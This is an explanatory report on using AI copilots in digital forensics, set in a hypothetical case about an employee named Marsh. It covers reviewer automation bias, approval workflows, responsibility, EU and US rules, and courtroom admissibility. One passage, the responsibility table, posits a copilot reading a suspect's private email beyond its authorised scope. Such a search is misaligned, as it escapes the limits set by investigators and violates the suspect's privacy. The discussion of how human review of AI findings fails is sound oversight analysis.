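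The check is stronger if it is blind, meaning that the second person gets the question (such as "When did this file appear, and what could have created it?") and the evidence, but not the copilot's answer. This takes longer than reading and approving a finding. Sampling findings can't reveal omissions, as Bauge and colleagues note, because a missing finding is never in the sample. To look for omissions, the laboratory can draw a few sources at random, such as the event logs for one day, and have someone examine them from scratch.

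Reviewers may check less when they believe the copilot rarely makes mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a simulation in which an AI model, standing in for a human reviewer, checked briefs drafted by another model. When the reviewer's prompt gave the drafter's true error rate of 30 per cent, it looked something up in all 40 reviews. When the prompt falsely gave a rate of 3 per cent, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of the briefs. Across the whole experiment, the reviewer corrected the figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed the error. The 16 errors that got through were all in reviews where it had not looked up such a line.

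In the simulation, checking less saved 21 minutes per draft, but each wrong figure took 600 minutes to correct, resulting in an average loss of 135 minutes per draft. The prompt set those times, and people may behave differently. Even so, a laboratory should be careful about saying in its training material that a copilot is accurate, because a reviewer could easily take this as permission to open fewer records.

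### Adding a second examiner

A second reviewer doesn't necessarily catch more errors. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong directions. Two examiners reviewing the copilot's report together are in much the same position.

The low consistency in Sunde and Dror's study suggests having two examiners work separately, since they will find more between them if they miss different traces. Suppose each finds 6 of the 11 traces and their misses are independent. The chance that both miss a given trace is then (5/11)², or about 21 per cent, so together they would find almost 9. The gain would be smaller in practice because some traces are hard for everyone to find. The second examiner should start from the evidence and compare notes with the first only at the end. A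 second examination is too expensive for most cases, so it makes sense to reserve it for findings that could lead to someone losing their job or liberty.

### Drafts until a named person approves them

Valhuntir is an incident response platform in which a language model directs forensic tools, and SANS uses it in its FOR508 course. Its *User Guide* warns that a user who just tells the system to "Find Evil", the prompt from Lee's demonstration, will more than likely get hallucinations.

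The model is supposed to show the examiner the log entry itself, not a summary, and get her agreement in the chat before it records a finding. The finding must separate what the evidence contains from what it might mean. For the price list, the observation would be a creation time of 14:02:17 UTC, and the interpretation would be that someone copied the file. The model also has to state its confidence and justify it.

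The software then looks for the cited tool calls in its logs. It ranks a finding highest if the tool server recorded the call, and lowest if the only record is the model's own list of the commands it ran. It rejects a finding that has neither. Everything that passes becomes a draft. An examiner can edit, approve or reject each draft, and has to enter her password to commit her decisions. Only approved findings go into the report. Valhuntir also uses her password to compute a signature for each finding she approves, so she can detect later changes.

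This establishes who approved what, but not how carefully they reviewed it. In the review portal, one key moves to the next finding and another approves it, and a single terminal command can approve several findings by number. An examiner could get through 60 drafts in a couple of minutes. The guide gives no figures for how many errors examiners catch this way. Emil Opachevsky, whose company Cyincore is building a commercial platform with a similar approval step, told Forensic Focus that an analyst reviewing dozens of findings can easily miss a well-constructed hallucination. He proposes that the software require verifiable proof for every finding. That would stop an invented registry key, but not the 14:02 claim, which has a real record behind it.

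Requiring examiners to approve findings by name may improve their checking less than expected. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance in a simulator. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this was a post hoc finding, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues that had never appeared. An examiner's memory of checking a finding is therefore poor evidence that she did, so she should note which record she opened and what she concluded before she approves it.

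In Valhuntir's last step, the model writes the narrative sections of the report after the examiner has approved the findings. It could turn "a copy of the price list appeared" back into "Marsh copied the price list" without changing any approved finding, and the signatures would still match. The examiner therefore has to compare the finished text with the findings she approved before she signs it.

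## Assigning responsibility and meeting disclosure rules

An examiner who signs a report answers for its findings. But she usually didn't choose the copilot, write its software or set the time allowed for the review. Her supervisor, her agency and the vendor did, and they should answer for those decisions.

### Four failures

The table below assumes that the police have taken over the Marsh case. No statute sets out professional duties in this form, so the way the table divides them is a matter of judgement. Legal liability also depends on the country, the contract and the harm.

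| Failure | Examiner | Supervisor | Agency | Vendor | Record that would show what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong tool parameter.** The copilot searches for logons on 11 March 2025 instead of 2026 and finds none. | Checks the inputs of each call behind a finding she adopts | Has someone rerun a sample of calls | Tests the copilot before use and after each update | Makes the harness warn about dates outside the case period; publishes known faults | Inputs and outputs in the audit log; versions of the model, harness and tool |
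| **False finding signed off.** "Marsh copied the price list at 14:02." | Opens the record and considers other causes before approving | Allows enough time; orders a second examination of any accusation | Limits the number of reports per examiner | Shows the raw record beside the claim; doesn't overstate accuracy | The examiner's notes, approval times, and the draft and final wording |
| **Search beyond scope.** The copilot reads Marsh's private email. | Sets the scope before the run and stops at its limits | Decides whether to seek wider authority | Gets legal advice; enforces the scope in software | Builds limits that block access and log refused attempts | The warrant, the settings, and the log of permitted and refused calls |
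| **Exculpatory evidence never opened.** Nobody decodes the syncing program's log, which would show that Marsh did not copy the file. | Lists rival explanations; reviews the unread sources | Questions the decision to stop | Tells prosecutors, and through them the defence, what nobody examined | Reports every source that its tools could not read | An inventory of all the evidence, the list of unread sources, and the written reason for stopping |

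The fourth failure is the hardest to reconstruct, because an audit log has no entry for a file that nobody opened. An outsider can find such a file only by comparing the log with a full inventory of the evidence, so the examiner should make that inventory before the run.

Who is responsible can also depend on what the log shows. If it shows that the copilot requested entries from 2025, the examiner could have seen this, and she should answer for missing it if she had time to look. If it shows a request for 2026 and the tool returned entries from 2025, the fault is probably in the vendor's software. The agency would share the blame if it had installed an update without testing it.

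A company that hosts the language model is a fifth party, and it can change the model without telling any of the parties in the table. The agency's contract should require notice of such changes.

### Which uses of evidence the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act divides these duties mainly between the provider, who develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. In the table above, the vendor is usually the provider and the agency the deployer.

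The Act lists high-risk uses in *Annex III*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. Two law-enforcement uses on the list matter most for copilots. Point 6(c) covers systems intended to evaluate the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or prosecution. Point 6(e) covers profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's behaviour, interests, movements or similar traits.

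The Act does not draw a clear line between handling evidence and evaluating it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) draw that line fairly narrowly. The next table applies the guidelines to tasks a copilot might do for the police in the Marsh case.

| Task | Likely classification under the draft |
|---|---|
| Recover deleted spreadsheets | Not high-risk |
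| Search the laptop for client names | Not high-risk |
| Build a timeline of 11 March | Not high-risk |
| Check whether someone altered a file's dates | High-risk, as a test of authenticity |
| Compare Marsh's statement with the logs to judge whether she is credible | High-risk, as a test of a source's reliability |
| Infer from her habits and movements whether she is a likely suspect | High-risk, as profiling |
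| Test whether a syncing program could have created the price list | Unclear |

The last task, in which the copilot tests what caused a genuine timestamp, is typical of a copilot's work. It could be called analysis of reliable evidence, which the draft would leave out. But the draft also counts checking whether evidence "aligns with other available information" as evaluating reliability, and Mulder's alternative-narrative phase involves a very similar check.

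A vendor can't avoid high-risk classification by splitting the agent into harmless parts or adding a human approval step. The European Commission would assess linked components together, expressly including agentic systems, if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. So a copilot that mostly searches and extracts could still be high-risk because of one phase that tests authenticity. Human involvement can help show that a task is narrow or preparatory, which may qualify the system for an exemption, but a system that profiles people can't use that exemption.

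Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* defines this to include purposes stated in promotional and sales materials, so a vendor that advertises its agent for verifying court evidence will find it hard to argue later that the agent only searches files.

### Copilots outside these rules

Point 6 probably does not cover a copilot that police use only for extraction, search and timelines, one that a customs or tax authority uses only for administrative work, or one that a company uses for its own internal investigation. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security. A private laboratory working for the police is not exempt, because point 6 covers use on behalf of law enforcement.

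A copilot sold for investigating staff misconduct could still be high-risk under the Act's employment section, because point 4(b) covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate the behaviour of workers. An employer would then have to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using it.

Agencies that build their own copilot may take on unexpected duties. A police laboratory that combines Mulder with a hosted model for a high-risk purpose and puts the result into service under its own name becomes the provider. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the text of this year's amendments, requires such a provider to have a written agreement with the model's supplier about information and technical access. The same rule exempts people who publish free, open-source tools, so the laboratory could demand help from the model company but not from Mulder's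 developers.

The amendments also postponed the duties for systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. According to Modulos, which sells compliance software, a high-risk system already on the market by the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one used by a public authority must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that buys a copilot in 2027 might therefore have almost three more years to comply. It could lose that time, though, because copilots change often, and a new model or set of tools could qualify as a significant change.

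The Commission may also change where it draws the line between handling and evaluating evidence. Secure Privacy, another compliance vendor, reports that consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The law firm Gowling WLG points out that even the final guidelines will not be binding unless the Court of Justice affirms them.

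### Oversight, logs and deployers' duties

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable the overseer to "remain aware" of automation bias.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, since training about it didn't reduce errors of omission in experiments by Skitka and colleagues. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also criticises the rule, arguing that the Act divides responsibility unevenly between providers and deployers, and that its focus on providers doesn't adequately deal with design and context as causes of the bias. In a forensic laboratory, that context includes backlogs and deadlines, which the vendor doesn't control.

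The Act requires two people to separately confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, with exceptions for the police. A copilot's finding that Marsh copied client files would legally need only one overseer.

It is also unclear how a regulator would check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments that measure how effective overseers are. A checklist could confirm that a copilot has a stop button and a warning about automation bias. To find out whether the examiner catches errors, the agency would have to plant errors in a practice report and count how many she finds.

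Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and significant modifications and monitor the system in use. It specifies minimum contents, including the times of use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't expressly require a copilot to record every tool call or to make later changes to the log detectable. Mulder's log may therefore contain more about the machine's work than the law requires, but the agency still has to record what its own reviewers did.

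The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties. An agency must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator, although police don't have to disclose sensitive operational data. A public authority must also check that the system is registered in the EU's database, and may not use it if it isn't.

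The agency must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. Six months is too short for many criminal cases, where an appeal can come years after the examination. It makes more sense to keep the logs for as long as the case file, and to export a copy from any hosted service before the provider deletes its own.

Deployers generally have to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. For law enforcement, the Act refers instead to the EU's directive on police data, which lets states delay or restrict that information to protect an investigation. Marsh might therefore not learn of the copilot through this rule during the investigation.

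The Act's rule on AI literacy applies even to a copilot outside the high-risk class. The amendments softened this rule. Deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level. This is a much lower standard than the "necessary competence" that Article 26 requires of an overseer.

### Laws on AI-assisted police reports

Some American states' laws on AI in police reports apply sooner. California's SB 524 is the most detailed of these. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Utah's shorter law, passed the same year, requires a disclaimer and the officer's certification that the report is accurate.

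California's SB 524 requires each agency to have a policy on AI-assisted reports. Every page of such a report must name the AI program and carry the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence," according to LCW's *SB 524* (2025), a law firm's summary. The officer who prepared the report must sign it, and the California Legislature's *SB 524* adds that an AI draft doesn't count as the officer's official statement. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report. The California Senate also describes a record of who created the report and which video or audio footage the AI used.

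According to the digest on CalMatters, a contracted vendor may not share, sell or otherwise use the information an agency gives it for processing, with some exceptions.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) describes the product legislators had in mind, software that turns an officer's body camera audio into a first draft of a police report. The law fits a copilot that analyses a laptop less well, and whether it applies probably depends on what the officer does with the output.

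If the investigator pastes the copilot's account of the USB stick into her police report, she has to disclose that AI wrote part of it. The disclosure rule probably doesn't apply if she reads the copilot's findings, opens the records and writes every sentence herself. But the copilot may still have influenced her conclusion far more than a grammar checker would, by choosing which records she opened.

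The rule on drafts is harder to apply. The California Legislature defines a first draft as the initial document or narrative produced solely by AI. Mulder's report is a document that AI produced, so a defence lawyer could argue that the agency must keep it. The agency could reply that Mulder's report was an analysis, and that the officer wrote the first draft of the police report herself. The definition of a contracted vendor leaves a similar gap. It covers companies that supply AI for generating a draft police report, so a company that supplies only forensic analysis may fall outside the limits on using the agency's data.

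Even full compliance with these rules would reveal little about an investigation. A footer naming the program and a record of who used it would not show that the copilot had confused two drives. An agency can choose to go further by keeping the audit log with the case and disclosing the use of AI in analysis as well as in writing. For the Marsh case, the note could read: "An AI agent selected and ran forensic tools on the laptop image. I checked the records behind findings 1 to 8. The agent did not examine the file-syncing log." This gives the defence something specific to ask for, whatever the rules of evidence then require.

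### Professional and police frameworks

Several frameworks go further than these laws in describing good practice, but few are binding.

| Framework | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UNICRI–INTERPOL *Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement* (2023, revised 2024) | Principles of lawfulness, minimising harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance, with questionnaires on readiness and risk | Voluntary |
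| AP4AI accountability principles (2022), from a project of Europol's Innovation Lab and the research centre CENTRIC | Twelve principles, including independence, explainability, redress and the power to compel an agency to provide information | Voluntary |
| SWGDE's best-practice guides | Technical guidance for examiners, on which the SANS framework draws | Voluntary, unless a laboratory or its accreditor adopts them |
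| *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2023), from the UK's National Police Chiefs' Council | Commitments to lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust use | A commitment by police chiefs, without the force of law |
| Forensic Science Regulator's code of practice for England and Wales (in force since October 2023) | Requirements for regulated forensic work, including competent staff and validated methods | Statutory |

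The toolkit from INTERPOL and UNICRI, a United Nations institute for research on crime and justice, is most useful before an agency buys a copilot, because managers who fill in its questionnaires have to consider who could be harmed and who would be in charge. The AP4AI principles are stronger on what happens afterwards. One principle is that an oversight body can compel the agency to hand over information, which would include the audit log, the test results and the supervisor's decisions about workload. Neither framework would help the examiner work out whether a file's creation time shows that a person copied it.

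SWGDE and the Regulator deal more directly with that work. The Regulator's code matters most for accountability. Breaking it isn't itself a crime or grounds for a lawsuit, but a court can take a breach into account, so an examiner in England who uses an unvalidated copilot for regulated work may have to explain why. She should check which version of the code was in force when she did the work and whether her task was a regulated activity.

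A validated method also protects the investigator who signs. If the agency has tested the copilot on known cases and recorded its typical errors, she can show which risks she was told about. Without those tests, the agency is using her signature to make up for testing it didn't do.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

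One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, who had misjudged the state of the reactor partly because of misleading instruments.

A copilot can put an examiner in a similar position. The word "confirmed" beside a finding may mean only that the software found the cited tool call. Suppose she signs 60 such findings and one is false. The agency has saved weeks of work and the vendor has sold a licence, but she is the one who must answer the lawyer's questions in court. Her failure to catch the error would have been predictable, because reviewers in the Magentic-UI studies missed nearly half of the wrong answers.

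Ben Green makes a related argument against laws that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He says the evidence doesn't support the assumption that people can do this job, and that these laws can make a flawed system look safe.

Barnhart's reason for keeping attribution with the examiner suggests the reply that a person accused of a crime needs someone who can explain the finding and be questioned about it. A language model can't take an oath or be fired. Unlike an operator in an emergency, the examiner can also leave a finding out, call it unresolved, or spend another day on it. She therefore controls what she asserts under her own name, even if she doesn't control how the copilot reached its conclusion.

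This reply is persuasive for false findings in her report, if she can really refuse to sign them, but weaker for omissions. If the copilot never listed the syncing program's log and nobody gave her an inventory, she had no decision to make about the log. Responsibility for the omission belongs mainly to whoever supplied an incomplete list or decided she didn't need an inventory.

### When sign-off is fair

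It is fair to hold an examiner responsible for an error they signed off on if they had the time, authority and information to catch it. The AI Act covers these conditions only partly. Article 26 lists competence, training, authority and support, but "support" at best implies time.

A supervisor can estimate how long checking will take before assigning the case. Suppose 8 of the report's 60 findings accuse someone or rule something out, and each takes 45 minutes to check. That is six hours. Checking half of the other 52 at 10 minutes each adds four hours and 20 minutes. If the supervisor gives the examiner one afternoon for the whole report, the supervisor has decided that most of this checking won't happen, and should put that decision in writing.

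Authority means that an examiner can stop the copilot, reject its findings and miss a deadline without being punished. An agency can test this with its own records. If examiners have approved every finding for a year, either the copilot is very accurate or they don't feel free to reject its findings.

The investigator who signs also needs the original records, the audit log, the list of unread sources, and the test results for the version she used. A vendor that withholds the log or known faults as trade secrets should not be able to rely on her signature as a safeguard. The agency should settle this in the contract before the first case.

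When one of these conditions is missing, she can limit what she certifies, for example by signing for the eight findings she verified and stating that she only sampled the others. The supervisor should then sign for the time she was given, and the agency for the decision to use the copilot. If the 14:02 claim later proves false, a court or an internal inquiry can see whether she overlooked a record she had in front of her or never had a realistic chance to open it.

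## Defending the findings in court

Suppose the police charge Marsh with stealing trade secrets, and an examiner plans to testify that someone using Marsh's account copied three client spreadsheets to a USB stick. A copilot led her to the records. In a US federal court, Marsh's lawyer can ask the judge before trial to exclude the testimony. The judge decides under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert witnesses. The prosecution must show that the testimony more likely than not helps the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. If the judge admits it, the lawyer can still cross-examine the examiner and call another expert.

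Federal judges draw on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, to decide whether a method is reliable. The decision lists testing, peer review, the known error rate, standards for using the method, and general acceptance in the field. Judges treat these factors as a guide and can weigh them differently from case to case.

### An agent without a fixed procedure

ARMOUR for FTK is an agent that Exterro has added to FTK, its forensic software. An investigator types a goal, and the agent decides which forensic actions to run and in what order. It can work across live computers, cloud accounts and communications, and returns a structured record. Exterro says the investigator keeps "complete responsibility for scope, findings, and all final decisions".

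In Above the Law's *Agentic AI For Forensics Investigations Is Fast, Auditable, And About To Bloody Daubert*, Joe Patrice argues that the Daubert factors assume a fixed, repeatable procedure, which an expert can explain to the court and an opposing expert can attack. An agent that picks a new sequence of actions for each query doesn't fit this assumption well. Harsh Behl, who runs forensic product management at Exterro, replies that an expert can review the agent's actions and turn them into defensible output. He adds that every finding must remain "transparent, defensible, and investigator-verified".

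Behl's reply works for findings that an investigator has verified. It doesn't show how often investigators verify findings or how many errors they catch, and the article gives no error rate for the product. Patrice himself accepts that a forensic investigator with a vetted tool and an auditable record can vouch for the result. He expects courts to start accepting studies of people who rely on agents.

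The objection also applies to people, since human examiners choose each step in response to the last one. Federal courts accept testimony based mainly on experience if the witness explains how that experience leads to the conclusion. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) would extend this requirement to AI. For the spreadsheets, an examiner can meet it by describing what jump lists record and why the dates suggest a copy. But if the copilot decided where to look, she can't explain the statement "Marsh copied nothing else" in the same way, because it depends on the copilot's whole search. She would have to defend the copilot itself as the method.

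### The Daubert factors applied to an agent

Although an agent's steps vary, a laboratory can test it by scoring its conclusions against an answer key. It is harder to establish whether the test resembles the case. Mulder's public test is fairly close to the Marsh case, but it covers only one version of Mulder with a few models.

A high test score can mislead a court if the test did not resemble the real work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, the July 2026 survey, contrasts two tests of language models. In the first, GPT-4o correctly answered 91 per cent of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, while human experts averaged 72 per cent. The second followed the real workflow of threat analysts, and no model performed acceptably on complex descriptions of attackers or on report quality. Newer models have replaced those tested, but a defence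 lawyer can still ask which kind of test produced a vendor's figure.

**Peer review.** Examiners can cite published research on jump lists and file timestamps, but there is much less research on agents. The survey covers 74 studies, more than 20 of which name hallucination as a concern. Only one measured it from start to finish in a system for investigating public sources, and it found a rate of 4 per cent under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce. The survey also found no shared benchmark and no tests of agents against deliberate attempts to mislead them. None of the systems it reviewed was designed for legal admissibility. It mainly covers public-source and cyber investigations, so it offers only indirect evidence about agents that examine disks.

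The Find Evil! judging and Mulder's published test reports can help an opposing expert, but neither amounts to peer review in a scientific journal.

**Known error rate.** A witness who testifies that "someone copied these spreadsheets" needs the rate of false reports of copying, while one who testifies that "nothing else was copied" needs the rate of missed copying. Mulder's published scores are too imprecise to establish either rate. They also describe the copilot's draft, whereas the court hears the version an examiner has reviewed.

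Error rates matter more for a language model than for a conventional parser, whose code an expert can read. A draft committee note in Furman's report advises judges to exclude AI output in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it. The note allows an exception if an expert explains how the system was trained and shows that its error rate is low, for example with validation studies.

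**General acceptance.** Examiners widely accept conventional forensic programs but have no comparable agreement about agents. SANS calls its own Protocol SIFT experimental and not admissible in court. A judge needs to know what specialists accept today, which a forecast of future use does not establish. Above the Law cites one such forecast, by the research firm Gartner, that agents will replace more than 70 per cent of traditional manual forensic investigation models by 2030. General acceptance matters most in states such as New York that still use the older *Frye* test, because that test centres on it.

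Agents do better on the remaining factor, standards for using the method, because a harness can enforce limits and record every call. Overall, though, an examiner would struggle to defend a copilot as a forensic method in its own right. Her position is much stronger if she uses it to locate records and then interprets them herself.

### Three ways to repeat the work

An opposing expert who asks whether a result is "reproducible" could mean any of three things.

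| Repetition | What happens | What agreement proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the log | Software repeats the recorded tool calls on the same evidence, without the model | The recorded outputs came from this evidence | Whether the copilot interpreted them correctly, and what it never opened |
| Rerunning the agent | The same model and harness investigate again from the start | The copilot tends to reach this finding | Whether the finding is true |
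| Independent examination | An examiner gets the question and the evidence, but not the copilot's answer, and uses a validated tool | The finding doesn't depend on the copilot | Whether the examiner shares a mistaken assumption with the copilot |

Replay takes the least effort of the three. It would return the same creation time for the price list, but it would not expose the false claim that Marsh copied the file at 14:02. A replay can also fail for harmless reasons. If a program prints the current time in its output, the hash changes on every run, so the expert has to compare the contents before alleging tampering.

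Reruns measure how consistently a copilot reproduces a finding. If a finding recurs with probability *r*, the chance that it appears in all of *n* independent reruns is *r*ⁿ. Setting *r*ⁿ to 5 per cent and solving for *r* gives its lower limit at 95 per cent confidence. If three out of three reruns match, the finding may still recur only 37 per cent of the time. Ten out of ten raise the lower limit to 74 per cent. Reruns cannot reveal an error that the copilot makes every time, such as misreading the time zone.

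A failed rerun doesn't disprove a finding, because the second run may never have opened the same evidence, such as the jump lists. In a comment to the federal rules committee, the New York City Bar Association asked whether courts will see variation between runs as inherently unreliable or accept some uncertainty. Dorothy Haraminac, a forensic practitioner, suggested in another comment that courts look for stability instead of reproducibility. Both parties also need access to the same model, which may be impossible once a provider has withdrawn it.

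Independent examination gives the strongest support for a particular finding. To test a claim that something did not happen, the examiner has to repeat the search as well as the interpretation.

### What judges have asked of experts who used AI

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reviewed several rulings for its May meeting. They indicate what an examiner should be ready to explain, although none concerned an agent that ran forensic tools.

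In *Matter of Weber*, decided in New York in October 2024, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to check his calculation of damages. He couldn't remember his prompt, name the chatbot's sources or explain how it worked. The court tried Copilot and got a different value each time it entered the same prompt. It found no evidence that the tool was reliable and considered the expert's calculations untrustworthy.

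The expert in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025) did better. He finished his report on the design of a splitting maul before asking ChatGPT to confirm his conclusions. The judge saw "little risk" that using ChatGPT had affected his method, because he had relied on his own analysis and decades of experience.

In *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), a damages expert used one program's ratings of how important certain patents were, but couldn't explain how it calculated them. He understood a second program's formula, but had no reason for giving all its inputs equal weight. The court excluded his testimony. An examiner who relied on a copilot's relevance scores to leave folders unopened could face the same questions.

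In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages from SkyECC, an encrypted phone service. Defence experts argued that someone had probably used AI to create them. The prosecution had only a general certificate stating that the files came from a storage medium held by European police. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without more evidence of their accuracy, such as testimony from a witness with personal knowledge. A matching hash wouldn't have solved this problem, because it can't show how somebody turned raw data into a spreadsheet.

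The examiner who checked the copilot's findings should be the one who testifies about them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court limited a forensic expert's ability to relay another analyst's statements to the jury in a criminal trial. According to Furman, lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such statements without disclosing them, and most appear to forbid it.

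### The argument that a copilot only generates leads

A prosecutor can argue that the copilot, like an anonymous caller, just suggested where to look, so only the examiner's later work needs defending. If a caller tells police that a suspect keeps a second set of accounts in his garage, and officers lawfully find them, the jury can judge the accounts without knowing whether the caller is usually right.

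The argument is strong when the examiner has derived the finding again from the source. If she reads Marsh's jump lists with a validated parser, interprets the dates and tests other explanations, an error in the copilot's reasoning does not affect that evidence. *Ferlito* offers some support, but the expert in that case reached his conclusion before he consulted the AI. An examiner who starts from a copilot's answer needs notes to show that she did more than agree with it.

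The argument is weaker for evidence the copilot didn't open. If it skipped the file-syncing log, the examiner could correctly confirm when the price list was created and still help convict Marsh of copying done by the syncing program. The copilot's choice of records would then have shaped the evidence, even though nobody offered its output in court.

*Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires US prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. This duty is harder to apply to a log that nobody has decoded, because the prosecution doesn't know what it contains. A copy of the disk image helps the defence only if they have the time, money and skill to search it. The prosecution should therefore also tell the defence which relevant sources neither the copilot nor the examiner read.

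A bad lead can also do harm long before a trial. In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man sued after police arrested and jailed him largely because of a false facial recognition match. He alleged that the officers had no training in the software, and the judge let his failure-to-train claim against the St. Louis police proceed. If police arrested Marsh based on a copilot's draft, they couldn't defend the arrest by promising to check the draft before trial.

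### Proposed Rule 707

The judge can apply Rule 702 to the examiner in the Marsh case because she testifies as an expert. The rule doesn't clearly apply if an officer with no forensic training runs a copilot and hands its report to the court. The ACLU told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that police officers often introduce output from tools they don't understand by testifying that they followed their training in using the tools.

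*United States v. Gafford* (2025) shows how little proof a court may require. A woman put an Apple AirTag in an envelope and tracked it to the defendant's home. She couldn't explain how the device worked, but she had tested one by mailing it to her brother. The appeals court accepted this under the rules on authentication, which set a lower standard than Rule 702.

The committee published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 to close this gap. It would apply to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same statement from a witness. The evidence would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements. The text exempts "the output of simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

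By the committee's count, three comments supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The main objections were these:

- **"Machine-generated" is too broad.** Lawyers feared for emails, dashcam videos and trucking logs. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, replied that the rule covers only output equivalent to expert opinion.
- **The rule would make AI evidence easier to admit.** Some commenters wanted to require an expert in every case. Capra answered that courts can already admit such output without one, and that the rule would add a test.
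- **Rule 702 is a poor fit for AI.** The Center for Democracy & Technology and five other groups argued that it tests a witness's knowledge and experience but not an AI system's training data. Capra considers the rule flexible enough for both.
- **It is too early.** The Department of Justice saw no demonstrated need for the rule. It also feared that a party might need two experts, one to vouch for the AI and another to give an opinion based on it.

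The last point matters most for copilots. An examiner can explain what a jump list records but may know little about how a language model works. If her opinion depends on the model's judgement, the prosecution may need a second witness under the existing rules too. It should need only her if she has derived the finding again from the source.

The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated evidence" and drops the exemption for simple instruments. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence, but would allow other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party offering the evidence would also have to give reasonable notice. The draft note suggests that judges consider warning jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong.

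Neither version is in force. In May, the committee decided against a second round of public comment, and in June the Standing Committee, which oversees it, took no action, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that speakers at expert panels on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Even if the work continues, no version could take effect for more than three years, according to a May estimate in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

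### England and Wales

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. In 1999, Parliament repealed a requirement to prove that the computer was operating properly. The Post Office scandal exposed the danger of the presumption. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases linked to Horizon, a faulty accounting system. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

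The presumption that a computer was working properly is poorly suited to a copilot, because a language model can run as designed and still produce a false finding. To challenge the presumption, the defence needs some sign that the system was unreliable, which is hard to find without the log and the test results. The presumption also doesn't establish that an examiner's interpretation is right, and her expert opinion needs a sufficiently reliable basis of its own.

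English law is more explicit than US law about unexamined evidence. The code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires investigators to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether they point towards or away from the suspect. The police would need a good reason for leaving Marsh's file-syncing log undecoded, whatever the copilot recommended.

### What the defence needs

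The defence can't test a copilot's work from the final report alone. Several comments on Rule 707 listed what a party should disclose. The most detailed list, from the lawyer Robert Thies, includes the system's version, its inputs and settings, who ran it, intermediate results, known error rates, and what records the system keeps or deletes. The table adapts these items to a copilot and adds the sources nobody read.

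| Material | What the defence can do with it | Example from the Marsh case |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log with complete outputs | Replay the calls and check the interpretation | See whether the copilot confused the USB stick with the backup drive |
| Prompts, brief and settings | Look for assumptions that steered the search | Learn that the brief repeated her manager's suspicion |
| Versions of the model, harness and tools | Rerun the agent and look up known faults | Find a bug in the jump list parser |
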